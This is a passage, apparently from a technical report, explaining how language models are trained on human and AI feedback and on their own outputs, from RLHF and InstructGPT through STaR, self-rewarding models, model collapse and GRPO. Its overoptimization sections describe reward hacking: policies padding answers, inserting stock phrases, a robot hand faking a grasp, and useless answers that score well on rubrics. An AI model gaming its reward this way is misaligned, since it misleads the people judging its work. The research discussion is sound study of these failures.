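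For example, suppose that a prompt has only two possible answers, A with a reward of 2 and B with a reward of 1, and that β is 0.5. The starting model gives A 20 percent of the time, so its average reward is 1.2. A policy that always gave A would get a reward of 2 and a penalty of 0.8, for the same total of 1.2. The best policy gives A about 65 percent of the time, for a reward of 1.65, a penalty of 0.24 and a total of 1.41. Without the penalty, training would push A to 100 percent, even if the reward model had scored it too high.

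### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, first tried the method on tasks with a known score, which they hid from the learning system. Contractors watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and typically took three to five seconds to choose between them. A clip's reward was the sum of the rewards predicted for each moment in it. The formula also allowed for a 10 percent chance that a contractor chose at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

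With 700 human comparisons per task, simulated robots learned nearly as well as they did from the true score. On Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, the method matched ordinary reinforcement learning in some games and fell short in others. It never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

The backflip task had no built-in score, so the researchers made 900 comparisons, in less than an hour, from which a simulated one-legged robot learned to flip, land upright and do it again. They would have had trouble writing a formula for a good backflip or demonstrating one by controlling the robot's joints, but they could recognise one. Because good work can be easier to recognise than to produce, a model later had some chance of learning from its own judgments.

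Human feedback was already so cheap that using less of it hardly mattered. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 for computing and about $36 for labels, which took five hours of work at the US minimum wage.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI applied the method to its language model GPT-3 in 2022. GPT-3 had learned only to predict text, so it often continued a request instead of carrying it out. In one example, picked to illustrate the problem, a user asks in French for a story about a time-traveling frog. GPT-3 continues with more story requests, while the retrained model, InstructGPT, starts telling the story.

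*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank model outputs. OpenAI produced the starting model by fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts with contractor-written answers. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine outputs each, which is an efficient way to collect comparisons because ranking nine outputs gives 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model on these rankings, then used it for reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. To keep the model from losing older skills, OpenAI added a term to the objective equal to γ times the average log-probability that the model gives to pretraining text, where γ sets how much that text counts.

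Contractors preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3 in 85 percent of comparisons, and in 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included examples of the desired behavior. They even preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

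Ouyang and colleagues report compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The last two columns below convert their figures using the hypothetical GPU from the first section, at $2 an hour. OpenAI's actual costs would have been higher on the chips of the time.

| Stage, 175 billion parameters | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining | GPU-hours | Cost |
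|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% | 218,000 | $437,000 |
| Fine-tuning on written answers | 4.9 | 0.13% | 290 | $590 |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 1.6% | 3,600 | $7,200 |

The two later stages made the model more useful and together took less than 2 percent of the pretraining compute, not counting the reward model, failed experiments or the contractors' wages. But people can prefer a model's answers without the model being more capable. Reinforcement learning made the model worse on several standard language benchmarks, and mixing in pretraining text only partly reversed this. The small InstructGPT mostly did what people asked, which GPT-3 often failed to do, but nothing in the comparison suggests that it knew more. For recursive self-improvement, the model would have to get better at AI research, not just more pleasant to use.

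InstructGPT was also trained in close to a single round of feedback. Ouyang and colleagues point out that the process can be repeated by collecting comparisons on the latest policy and training a new reward model, but most of their comparisons came from the fine-tuned models they started with.

### When a model writes the feedback

Later in 2022, Anthropic replaced some of the human labels with labels from a model. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) aimed to train an assistant that would refuse harmful requests and explain why. They wrote 16 short principles for each of the two training stages and called the principles a constitution.

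In the first stage, a model that people had already trained to be helpful answered a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply. It then criticised and rewrote its answer four times, using a randomly chosen principle each time. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were still generally less harmful. Asking large models for a rewrite without a critique worked nearly as well.

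In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and another model chose the less harmful one based on one of the principles for that stage. The researchers used the probabilities this model assigned to the two answers as the label, so uncertain choices counted for less than confident ones. This produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons. The researchers added 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a reward model on both sets, and then continued as in ordinary RLHF.

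Crowdworkers judged the resulting models more harmless than models trained on human labels for harm, at a given level of helpfulness. The comparison somewhat favored the new method, because the older labels came from a time when workers tended to reward evasive answers such as "I can't answer that", while the crowdworkers in the new tests had instructions to prefer an explanation. Some of the advantage may come from clearer instructions. Written principles make instructions easy to change, and Bai and colleagues list this as one of their aims, since changing the goal no longer required collecting new labels.

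Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google compared human and AI feedback more directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained policies in the same way on each kind of feedback and asked people to judge the results against a fine-tuned baseline. For summaries, people preferred the policy trained on AI feedback to the baseline 71 percent of the time and the one trained on human feedback 73 percent. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63 and 64 percent. Both policies wrote longer summaries than the baseline, and correcting for length lowers the summary figures to 59 and 61 percent. On prompts about harm, people rated 88 percent of answers harmless with AI feedback, 76 percent with human feedback and 64 percent for the baseline.

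The AI labels were much cheaper than human ones. Lee and colleagues estimated their cost using GPT-4's 2023 prices. They ran each comparison twice, with the answers in opposite order, because models tend to favor one position. Each run took about 830 tokens of input and 61 of written reasoning, and the two runs together cost $0.06. A human labeling service charged about $0.11 per 50 words, or $0.67 for the average comparison of 304 words. At these prices, labeling the 92,000 comparisons in the summary dataset would cost about $5,500 with the model and $62,000 with people, excluding the cost of training the people or setting up the model.

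### How much of this is self-improvement

In most of these experiments, a large model provided the feedback used to train a smaller one. Lee and colleagues used the largest version of Google's PaLM 2 to label outputs for the smallest, which is closer to copying a better model's preferences than to self-improvement. They then used a labeler the same size as the policy, and people still preferred the trained policy's summaries to the baseline's 68 percent of the time.

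Lee and colleagues also removed the separate reward model. Instead, a language model rates each output from 1 to 10 during training. The reward is the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. On helpful dialogue, the rater and the starting policy had the same weights, and people preferred the trained model's outputs to the starting policy's 66 percent of the time. Lee and colleagues reasonably call this strict self-improvement.

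This was a modest kind of self-improvement because the rater stayed fixed while the policy improved. In a recursive version, the improved model would become the next judge, as researchers later arranged with models that score their own answers over several rounds. The quality of the judge also limited what the policy could learn. On summaries, the largest PaLM 2 agreed with human preferences 78 percent of the time, about as often as people agree with each other, but the smallest agreed only 63 percent of the time. When the researchers swapped the order of two summaries, the smallest model picked the same position again in 56 percent of cases.

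AI feedback replaced most of the repetitive judging, but people still set the criteria and evaluated the results. At Anthropic, they wrote the principles and 42,496 of the provocative prompts and supplied every helpfulness label, and crowdworkers judged whether the final model was better. At Google, they chose the tasks, wrote the rating instructions, and read about a dozen outputs when choosing which version of each policy to keep.

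### True quality rises, then falls

A reward model only approximates the judgments of the people it learned from, and its errors matter more the harder a policy is trained against it. If longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn to favor length, and the policy may then learn to write long answers whether or not the length helps. Researchers call this *reward hacking* or *overoptimization*. In an early case, one of Eurisko's heuristics added its own name to other rules' discoveries.

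In Lee and colleagues' experiments, policies ended their summaries with useless periods and spaces. Anthropic's policies, if trained for too long, began including "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in their replies to provocative prompts.

Measuring the effect properly would take an enormous number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, treated its scores as the truth, and had it label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, optimized against the proxies, and tracked how the gold score changed.

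They tried two kinds of optimization. In *best-of-n*, the policy's weights stay the same, and the system writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other was reinforcement learning. In both cases the proxy score kept going up, while the gold score rose and then fell, following these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in the gold score, and d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, measures how far optimization has gone. The constants α and β are fitted to the data and differ between the two methods. (This β is unrelated to the penalty strength above.) Roughly, α describes how fast true quality improves at first, and β describes how much the proxy's errors reduce true quality as the outputs become less familiar.

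With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n gain is 0.75 at d = 1, peaks at 1 when d = 2, falls back to 0.75 at d = 3 and reaches zero at d = 4. Beyond that point the optimized answers are worse than the policy's original ones, although the proxy score may be the highest yet. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls more slowly afterwards. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve using n up to 1,000 and correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 from it.

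The policy's size made surprisingly little difference. The gold score of a policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as that of one with 1.2 billion, although the larger policy gained less from the same reward model because it started out better. This is mildly encouraging, but Gao and colleagues warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

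The experiment also leaves out human error, because a gold model is right by definition, while a person may choose an output that only looks right. Christiano's team had seen this when a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it was grasping a ball.

### What the remedies cost

The remedy that takes the least compute is to stop training sooner, which avoids the fall in gold score but does not raise its peak. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty worked much like early stopping and gave no higher gold score at a given distance from the initial model than training without it. They caution that this result may depend on their settings.

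A larger reward model or more comparisons does raise it. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance, and above that more data helped at every size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much it helps. In a simplified model where the quality of answers follows a bell curve, they proved that the achievable gain grows roughly as

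√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. The smaller of the two sets the limit, so the safe amount of drift grows only with the logarithm of the data. They checked the dependence on M by having a reward model with 70 billion parameters label up to 300,000 comparisons for much smaller proxies. The formula fitted well, although for the smallest proxy log M without the square root fitted about equally well.

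Under either version, more labels bring rapidly diminishing returns. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40 percent. At Lee and colleagues' prices, 300,000 human labels cost about $200,000. The same money would buy 3.3 million AI labels, but even if those were just as good, the gain would rise by only another 9 percent. By this estimate, AI feedback saves a lot of money but adds little to the improvement from a single batch.

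Collecting new labels during training can work better than relying on old ones, because the new labels cover the kinds of output the policy has recently learned to produce. Christiano and colleagues found that reward models trained only on comparisons from the start of training did poorly. In Pong, one policy learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes collecting new human feedback on the latest models and training a new model in each round. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to ones trained on a fixed dataset. The review *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls the procedure effective but "expensive and time-consuming".

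Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit of training in several rounds with a new reward model each time. If k equal rounds cover a total distance d, the final gold score is β d log k higher than with a single round. Two rounds add 0.69βd, four add twice that and eight add three times that, so each further gain of the same size requires doubling the number of rounds. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, and it cannot hold for very large k. Eight rounds, each with a reinforcement learning run as large as InstructGPT's, would use about 13 percent of GPT-3's pretraining compute. That is feasible, but people also have to label each batch before the next round can start, so the wait may be a bigger obstacle than the compute.

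An AI judge removes most of that wait. Lee and colleagues had the judge rate outputs directly, so they did not use a reward model trained on old outputs. People preferred the resulting summaries 60 percent of the time over those produced using a same-size labeler and a separate reward model. The direct method instead requires compute to run the judge on every rollout.

Other methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a reward model or separate judge. This removes a training stage but doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's preferences. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

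### Feedback from people and models since 2025

Developers still divide feedback work between people and models, although GPT-3, PaLM 2 and the 2023 prices are out of date. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recommends trying AI feedback first and predicts that larger operations will eventually add human feedback. Some systems send the difficult cases to people and the rest to a model. The textbook's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias". People often disagree, but their mistakes partly cancel out over many labels. If a model consistently prefers confident answers, for example, collecting more of its labels won't remove that bias, and a policy can learn to exploit it.

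A statistical review with the same title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes recent work on combining plentiful but biased AI labels with a few good human ones. It also covers replacing preference labels with checks by a program, which is now the usual approach when answers can be verified.

The standard reward for open-ended expert work, such as a clinical report, is now based on a *rubric*, a weighted list of what an answer should include and which errors it should avoid. A judge model scores each item, and the total becomes the reward. According to *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), existing methods base the rubric on human data, such as an expert's answer or preference labels.

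Dai and colleagues tested what happens without that anchor. They had a model write both the medical questions and the rubrics, then asked a model to write a deliberately useless answer that would still score well. They counted a question–rubric pair as hackable unless an honest answer beat the useless one by at least 0.2 on the scoring scale. Nearly 99 percent of the pairs were hackable by this strict standard. Still, a third of the exploits contained wrong information that the rubric didn't penalize, and many others named the expected topics without saying anything useful about them.

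In most of the loops Chen and colleagues surveyed, a program or model produces the training signal, while people audit the results and decide whether to deploy the model.

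## Models trained on their own or another model's answers, 2022 to 2026

Developers can also use a judge's scores to pick out a model's good answers, then fine-tune on those answers as if people had written them.

### STaR, step by step

Models answer hard questions better when they write out their reasoning first. In 2022 few datasets contained written reasoning, but many contained questions with known answers. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had a model write the missing reasoning itself. One round of their method, the Self-Taught Reasoner, goes like this:

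1. **Generate.** The model sees about ten worked examples, then writes reasoning and an answer for each training question.
2. **Filter.** A program keeps the reasoning only if the answer matches the known one.
3. **Retry with a hint.** For each failed question, the model sees the correct answer and tries to write reasoning that leads to it. If it succeeds, the reasoning joins the training set without the hint.
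4. **Fine-tune.** Training starts again from the original pretrained weights and uses everything that passed. The resulting model generates the next round's reasoning.

Because of the restart in step 4, each round passes on better data, not better weights.

The base model was GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters. Its accuracy on CommonsenseQA, which has everyday questions with five options each, rose from 36.6 percent to 72.5 percent. Fine-tuning GPT-J on the answers alone gave 60 percent, and a fine-tuned GPT-3, thirty times larger, scored 73 percent. On the grade-school word problems of GSM8K, accuracy rose from 3.1 to 10.1 percent over 36 rounds without hints, then to 10.7 percent after ten more rounds with hints.

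A problem the model never solves contributes nothing to training, so without hints the loop ends when the model solves no new problems in a round. Hints helped a lot on CommonsenseQA but hardly at all on GSM8K, where the final model trained on only 28.7 percent of the questions. Zelikman and colleagues increased the number of fine-tuning steps by 20 percent each round, from 40 in the first to 7,912 in the thirtieth, then capped it to keep training time manageable.

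The loop also needs a model that sometimes succeeds. It could not start with GPT-2, an older and smaller model, even on addition. The filter checks only the answer, so it keeps bad reasoning that happens to reach the correct one. A random guess passes one time in five on questions with five options, and half the time on yes-or-no questions. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that this kind of training often harms calibration, so the model's confidence becomes a worse guide to whether it is right.

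### Why filtering can help

STaR gets outside information from its answer key. A loop can also work without a key if the model is better at checking answers than at producing them. A sudoku, for example, is hard to fill in but easy to check, because checking only means looking for repeated digits. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies the *generation–verification gap*, which is the average quality of a model's answers after it filters them using its own judgment, minus the average quality before.

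Suppose a share p of the answers is right, and the checker accepts right answers with probability a and wrong answers with probability b. After filtering, the share of right answers is

p·a / [p·a + (1 − p)·b]

If 400 of 1,000 answers are right, a checker that accepts 80 percent of the right answers and 20 percent of the wrong ones keeps 320 right and 120 wrong. The filtered set is 72.7 percent right, about 33 percentage points more than the original set. A checker that accepts answers by coin toss keeps about 200 right and 300 wrong, so the share of right answers stays at 40 percent. Whenever a checker accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate (a = b), the two rates cancel out of the formula, and filtering only makes the dataset smaller.

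If fine-tuning made the model as accurate as its filtered answers, two more rounds would raise its accuracy to 91.4 and then 97.7 percent. The gains would shrink from 33 points to 19 to 6, even though the checker stayed equally accurate.

This assumes that the checker's mistakes are random. If the checker always accepts the same wrong answers, such as ones based on a common misconception, the first round teaches the model to give them. After that, the model produces only answers that the checker accepts, so more filtering removes nothing, even though 27 percent of the answers are wrong. Real loops probably fall between these two cases.

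Song and colleagues found that a version of the gap grows with the compute used in pretraining, so larger models may gain more from training on their own answers. There was almost no gap on factual questions, where a model that doesn't know the date of a battle, for example, has little to check its guess against.

### ReST-EM: larger models and more attempts

STaR generated one solution per problem, and Zelikman and colleagues found that more random sampling let in too much bad reasoning. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues at Google DeepMind succeeded with many random attempts in *Beyond Human Data* (2023), using a much stronger model, PaLM 2. In each round, their method, ReST-EM, generated 32 solutions for each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, for a total of 240,000. They kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate,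 and dropped STaR's hints, which had produced too many right answers with wrong reasoning.

The larger PaLM 2 gained about 6 percentage points on MATH, most of them in the first round. It reached 41 percent in the second round and 41.9 percent in the third. Singh and colleagues also tried a single round with three times as many solutions from the starting model, which gave 40.3 percent. Three rounds therefore scored only 1.6 points higher than one large round with about the same number of attempts. Part of that difference could be chance, since they could not afford to repeat such runs.

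Accuracy fell in the second round on APPS, a set of programming problems with fewer than a third as many training examples. Scores on the training problems kept rising, so the model was probably overfitting, meaning it learned those particular problems instead of how to program.

Fine-tuning on the model's own solutions worked better than fine-tuning on human-written ones, even with one solution per question. This is encouraging for self-improvement, but it doesn't show how much of the skill is new. Singh and colleagues warn that the fine-tuned model's first attempt may still fall short of the best of many attempts. A survey by Chen and colleagues describes a continuing debate over whether post-training creates abilities or only brings out ones the model already had.

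### SPIN: the previous version as opponent

The loops above need problems with checkable answers. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, replaced the answer key with a dataset of good reference answers. In their method, SPIN, the current model answers each prompt in the dataset, and training teaches the next version to tell the reference answer, y, from the older version's answer, y′. The loss for prompt x is

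log(1 + exp(−m)), where m = λ log[p(y|x) / p_old(y|x)] − λ log[p(y′|x) / p_old(y′|x)]

Here p is the probability under the new model, p_old is the probability under the old one, and λ is a constant. The loss falls when training raises the probability of the reference answer by more than that of the old model's answer. This is the same Bradley–Terry loss used for reward models, except that the reference answer is always the preferred one. Once the model's answers match the reference answers, training has no difference left to learn from, so the dataset limits how much the model can improve.

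The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model and 50,000 prompts. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose by 2.66 points in the first round, then by 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19 in the next three. The settings exaggerate this slowdown somewhat, because the last two rounds used smaller training steps and the last one also kept the model closer to its predecessor.

Later rounds used more compute and produced smaller gains. The first round took 5.8 hours on eight A100 GPUs and each later round took 10.1, for a total of about 290 GPU-hours, or $580 at $2 per GPU-hour. The first round used about 17 GPU-hours per point gained, and the last used about 425.

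The reference answers in the SPIN experiments came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues written by OpenAI's models, although the paper presents SPIN as a way to get more out of human-written data. The 7-billion-parameter model was therefore partly learning to imitate a stronger model, so the results are weaker evidence for self-improvement than the method's name suggests.

### Self-Rewarding models: the model as judge

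Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, let the rater improve along with the model, whereas Google researchers had kept the rater fixed when they had a model train on its own ratings in 2023. They first fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer out of five, three times. It then trained on pairs made up of the best and worst answers to each prompt, using direct preference optimization (DPO).

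GPT-4 compared the model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The model's answers won 9.94 percent of the time after training on human data, 15.38 percent after one self-judged round and 20.44 percent after two. Without new grading examples, the model also became a better judge, and its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7 to 80.4 to 81.7 percent. This is one of the few loops in which the source of the training signal improves, as stricter definitions of RSI require. The improvement in judging was small, though, compared with the rise from 65.1 to 78.7 percent that came from the original grading examples.

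The answers also more than doubled in length over the two rounds, and judges tend to favor longer answers. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3 to 57.7 percent. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helps a model make better use of the knowledge it has, and they expected the effect to saturate.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tried to keep the judge improving. In the first two rounds, the model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, also compared its own judgments and trained on the better ones. After four rounds, its length-corrected win rate was 39.4 percent, compared with 35.5 percent for the ordinary self-rewarding method on the same base model. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* ran another self-judging loop on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and the model got worse in the third round. The paper suggests that reusing the same prompts every round may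 be the cause.

| Loop | Score | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReST-EM, larger PaLM 2 | MATH accuracy | – | – | 41.0 | 41.9 | – |
| SPIN, 7B | Average of six benchmarks | 58.1 | 60.8 | 62.1 | 63.0 | 63.2 |
| Self-Rewarding, Llama 2 70B | Win rate | 9.9 | 15.4 | 20.4 | – | – |
| Self-Rewarding, Llama 3 8B | Win rate, length-corrected | 22.9 | 26.9 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
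| Meta-Rewarding, Llama 3 8B | Win rate, length-corrected | 22.9 | 27.9 | 32.7 | 35.5 | 39.4 |
| Self-judging with fixed prompts, Llama 3 8B | Win rate, length-corrected | – | 20.3 | 21.8 | 16.9 | – |

Meta-Rewarding is the only loop in the table that was still making large gains in a fourth round. Four data points are too few to tell whether the gains would have continued.

Scores like these also don't show whether a gain came from a better judge or from one more round of training. To find out, researchers would have to train copies of the same model with the old judge and the new one, on the same budget. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that describe their systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claimed a better improvement procedure, only four made such a comparison. Only 22 percent of all 90 evaluated two or more reruns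 of the full loop. The paper also cites a self-play loop whose own judge accepted more and more answers while true accuracy stayed flat.

### Distillation

In *distillation*, a teacher model writes training data for a student model. The student is usually smaller, but it can also be the teacher's successor. Singh and colleagues found that the smaller PaLM 2 model learned more from the larger one's solutions than from its own, probably because the larger model had solved more of the problems.

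The Chinese company DeepSeek made a similar comparison in its *DeepSeek-R1* paper (2025). It fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on examples from a set of about 800,000, most of which contained reasoning generated by its much larger R1 model. The fine-tuned model solved 72.6 percent of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. The same base model solved 47 percent after reinforcement learning on its own attempts, which also cost more.

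Distillation can cost almost nothing compared with training from scratch. For *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned another 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Google model. Its score on the same competition rose from 27 to 50 percent, without extra thinking time during the test. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, or about 7 GPU-hours, which would cost $14 at $2 per hour. Alibaba pretrained the Qwen model on about 18 trillion tokens, which would take about 2.4 million GPU-hours, or $4.9 million, by the 6 × parameters × tokens rule and with the hypothetical GPU from the first section.

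The $14 does not include the cost of building the teacher or choosing the 1,000 questions. The training also only taught the student a way to use knowledge it already had from pretraining.

A developer can also use distillation to pass skills between generations of its models. DeepSeek fine-tuned its V3 model partly on reasoning from an early R1-type model, then built the released R1 on V3's pretrained weights. All of V3's post-training took 5,000 of the 2.79 million GPU-hours used to train the model, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

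Copying a teacher mostly helps a student model catch up, so a company that already has the best model has to make a better teacher out of it. AlphaGo Zero did this by adding search. On-policy self-distillation, which Chen and colleagues' survey dates to 2026, gives one copy of a model extra information, such as a worked solution. It then trains a second copy, which lacks that information, to match the first copy's probabilities for each token.

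### Model collapse

All of these loops add model-written text to the training data. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues tested what happens when such text replaces human writing completely. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that, and so on. The models got steadily worse at predicting real text. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

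Much of the damage comes from sampling. Suppose a phrase appears in one document in a thousand, and each generation learns from 1,000 documents written by the previous one. There is a 37 percent chance that none of the 1,000 contains the phrase, and then it is lost to later generations. After ten generations, only about one such phrase in six survives. Rare material disappears first, and the text becomes more uniform. Models also make errors, which the next generation learns as if they were facts.

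The experiment is a worst case, since developers have no reason to delete their human-written data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10 percent of the original data in every generation, the models got only slightly worse. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues went further in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They kept all the real data and added each generation's synthetic data to the pile. For a simple statistical model, linear regression, they proved that the test error after n generations is proportional to n if new data replace the old. If the data accumulate, the error is at most proportional to

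1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds 1.65. By generation n, the newest batch makes up only about 1/n of the pile, so its errors matter less and less. Experiments with small language models and with image generators showed the same pattern.

This reply seems convincing about runaway collapse. But the dataset grows every round, so training on all of it takes more compute each time. A model can also avoid collapse without improving. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) showed for a class of simple models that even 1 percent of poor synthetic data can stop performance from improving as the dataset grows.

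None of these experiments filters the synthetic text for quality, but the self-training loops do. An answer key or a good checker adds new information each round. STaR and ReST-EM also restart training from the original pretrained weights each round, so errors can't build up in the weights. Classic model collapse is therefore a smaller danger for these loops than overfitting or a judge that consistently misses the same kinds of errors.

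### Getting worse with a correct reward

A loop can break down even when its checker is always right. STaR is close to a simple kind of reinforcement learning in which a correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) used this kind of reward to train Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to write programs, with automatic tests checking each program. The training used REINFORCE, an early reinforcement learning algorithm.

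In one long run, the larger model went from solving 25 percent of problems to 81 percent in 50 training steps. By step 200 it solved almost none, although the problems and tests had not changed. Lin proposes that training first sharpens useful habits, then keeps narrowing the range of programs the model writes until it loses its general programming ability. That fits the data, though Lin didn't test it directly. The long run was a single trial, but the same rise and fall appeared in repeated runs of ten 20-step stretches, each starting from the final weights of the one before.

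A KL penalty, which is usually used to keep a model from drifting too far, didn't prevent the collapse. In a test with three 50-step stretches, the model without a penalty was at 6, 75 and 22 percent at the ends of the stretches, and the model with a fixed penalty was at 7, 10 and 8 percent. Lin thinks the penalty tied the model in each new stretch to the damaged model from the end of the previous one.

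Over ten stretches, ordinary REINFORCE left the larger model at 11.8 percent on average. Stopping early raised this to 22.2 percent. After each stretch, Lin went back to the best saved weights and limited the next stretch to just past the point where the peak had occurred. Switching to GRPO, a newer algorithm that scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem, gave 20.7 percent. But the model still lost about 17 points from its peak within each stretch, and when Lin combined GRPO with early stopping, one of the three runs ended at zero.

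Other researchers have had steadier results with similar rewards. *Beyond Binary* (2026) reports that two methods that scored programs by running them, one of them GRPO, kept improving throughout training, while a method that used a learned reward model collapsed after about 190 steps. Lin's models were small and the basic REINFORCE set-up was unusually fragile, so larger systems may not collapse at the same rate. Anyone running such a loop can easily limit the damage by testing the model often during a round and saving the weights before they get worse.

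## Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025) relied on reinforcement learning with problems whose answers a program can check. Both models write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, and R1 scored about as well as o1 on benchmarks. OpenAI published little about o1's training, so most public knowledge of the method comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

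The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a move from preference labels to signals such as correct answers, passed tests and valid proofs. A policy can raise its score from a reward model by giving longer or more confident answers, but this doesn't work with a verifier. Researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

DeepSeek's program checked mathematics problems by comparing the model's final answer, which had to be in a box, with the known one. It checked programming problems by running the code against test cases. A second reward of equal weight went to answers that kept the reasoning inside the required tags. DeepSeek avoided reward models for reasoning problems because it had seen policies exploit them in long runs, and because retraining reward models takes compute.

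### GRPO on one problem

The usual reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, PPO, needs a second network that predicts partway through a rollout how well the rollout will turn out. That network is typically about as large as the policy, and predicting this is hard when the only reward comes at the end. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced in earlier work, drops the second network and instead compares several attempts at the same problem.

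Suppose the model makes eight attempts at one problem and only the third and sixth are right. Leaving out the reward for format, the rewards are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433. Each attempt's *advantage* is

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The third and sixth attempts each get an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73. The other six each get (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

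Training then makes the two correct attempts more likely and the six wrong ones less likely, by maximizing the average over attempts of

min[ ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ] − β × KL penalty

Here ρ is the attempt's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it, so it starts at 1. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, raising a correct attempt's probability by more than 20 percent doesn't increase the objective any further. This keeps one lucky batch from moving the model too far. The KL penalty works as in RLHF, except that DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty never held the model close to its original weights.

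The size of the push depends on how many attempts succeed:

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training changes the model a lot after a rare success, but not at all when the model always or never solves a problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model therefore learns least from the hardest problems. If the model solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average, all eight attempts in a group fail 92 percent of the time.

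### R1-Zero and what it cost

DeepSeek first ran GRPO directly on the pretrained weights of its V3 model, with no worked examples to imitate. The model that became R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step, for a total of 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps.

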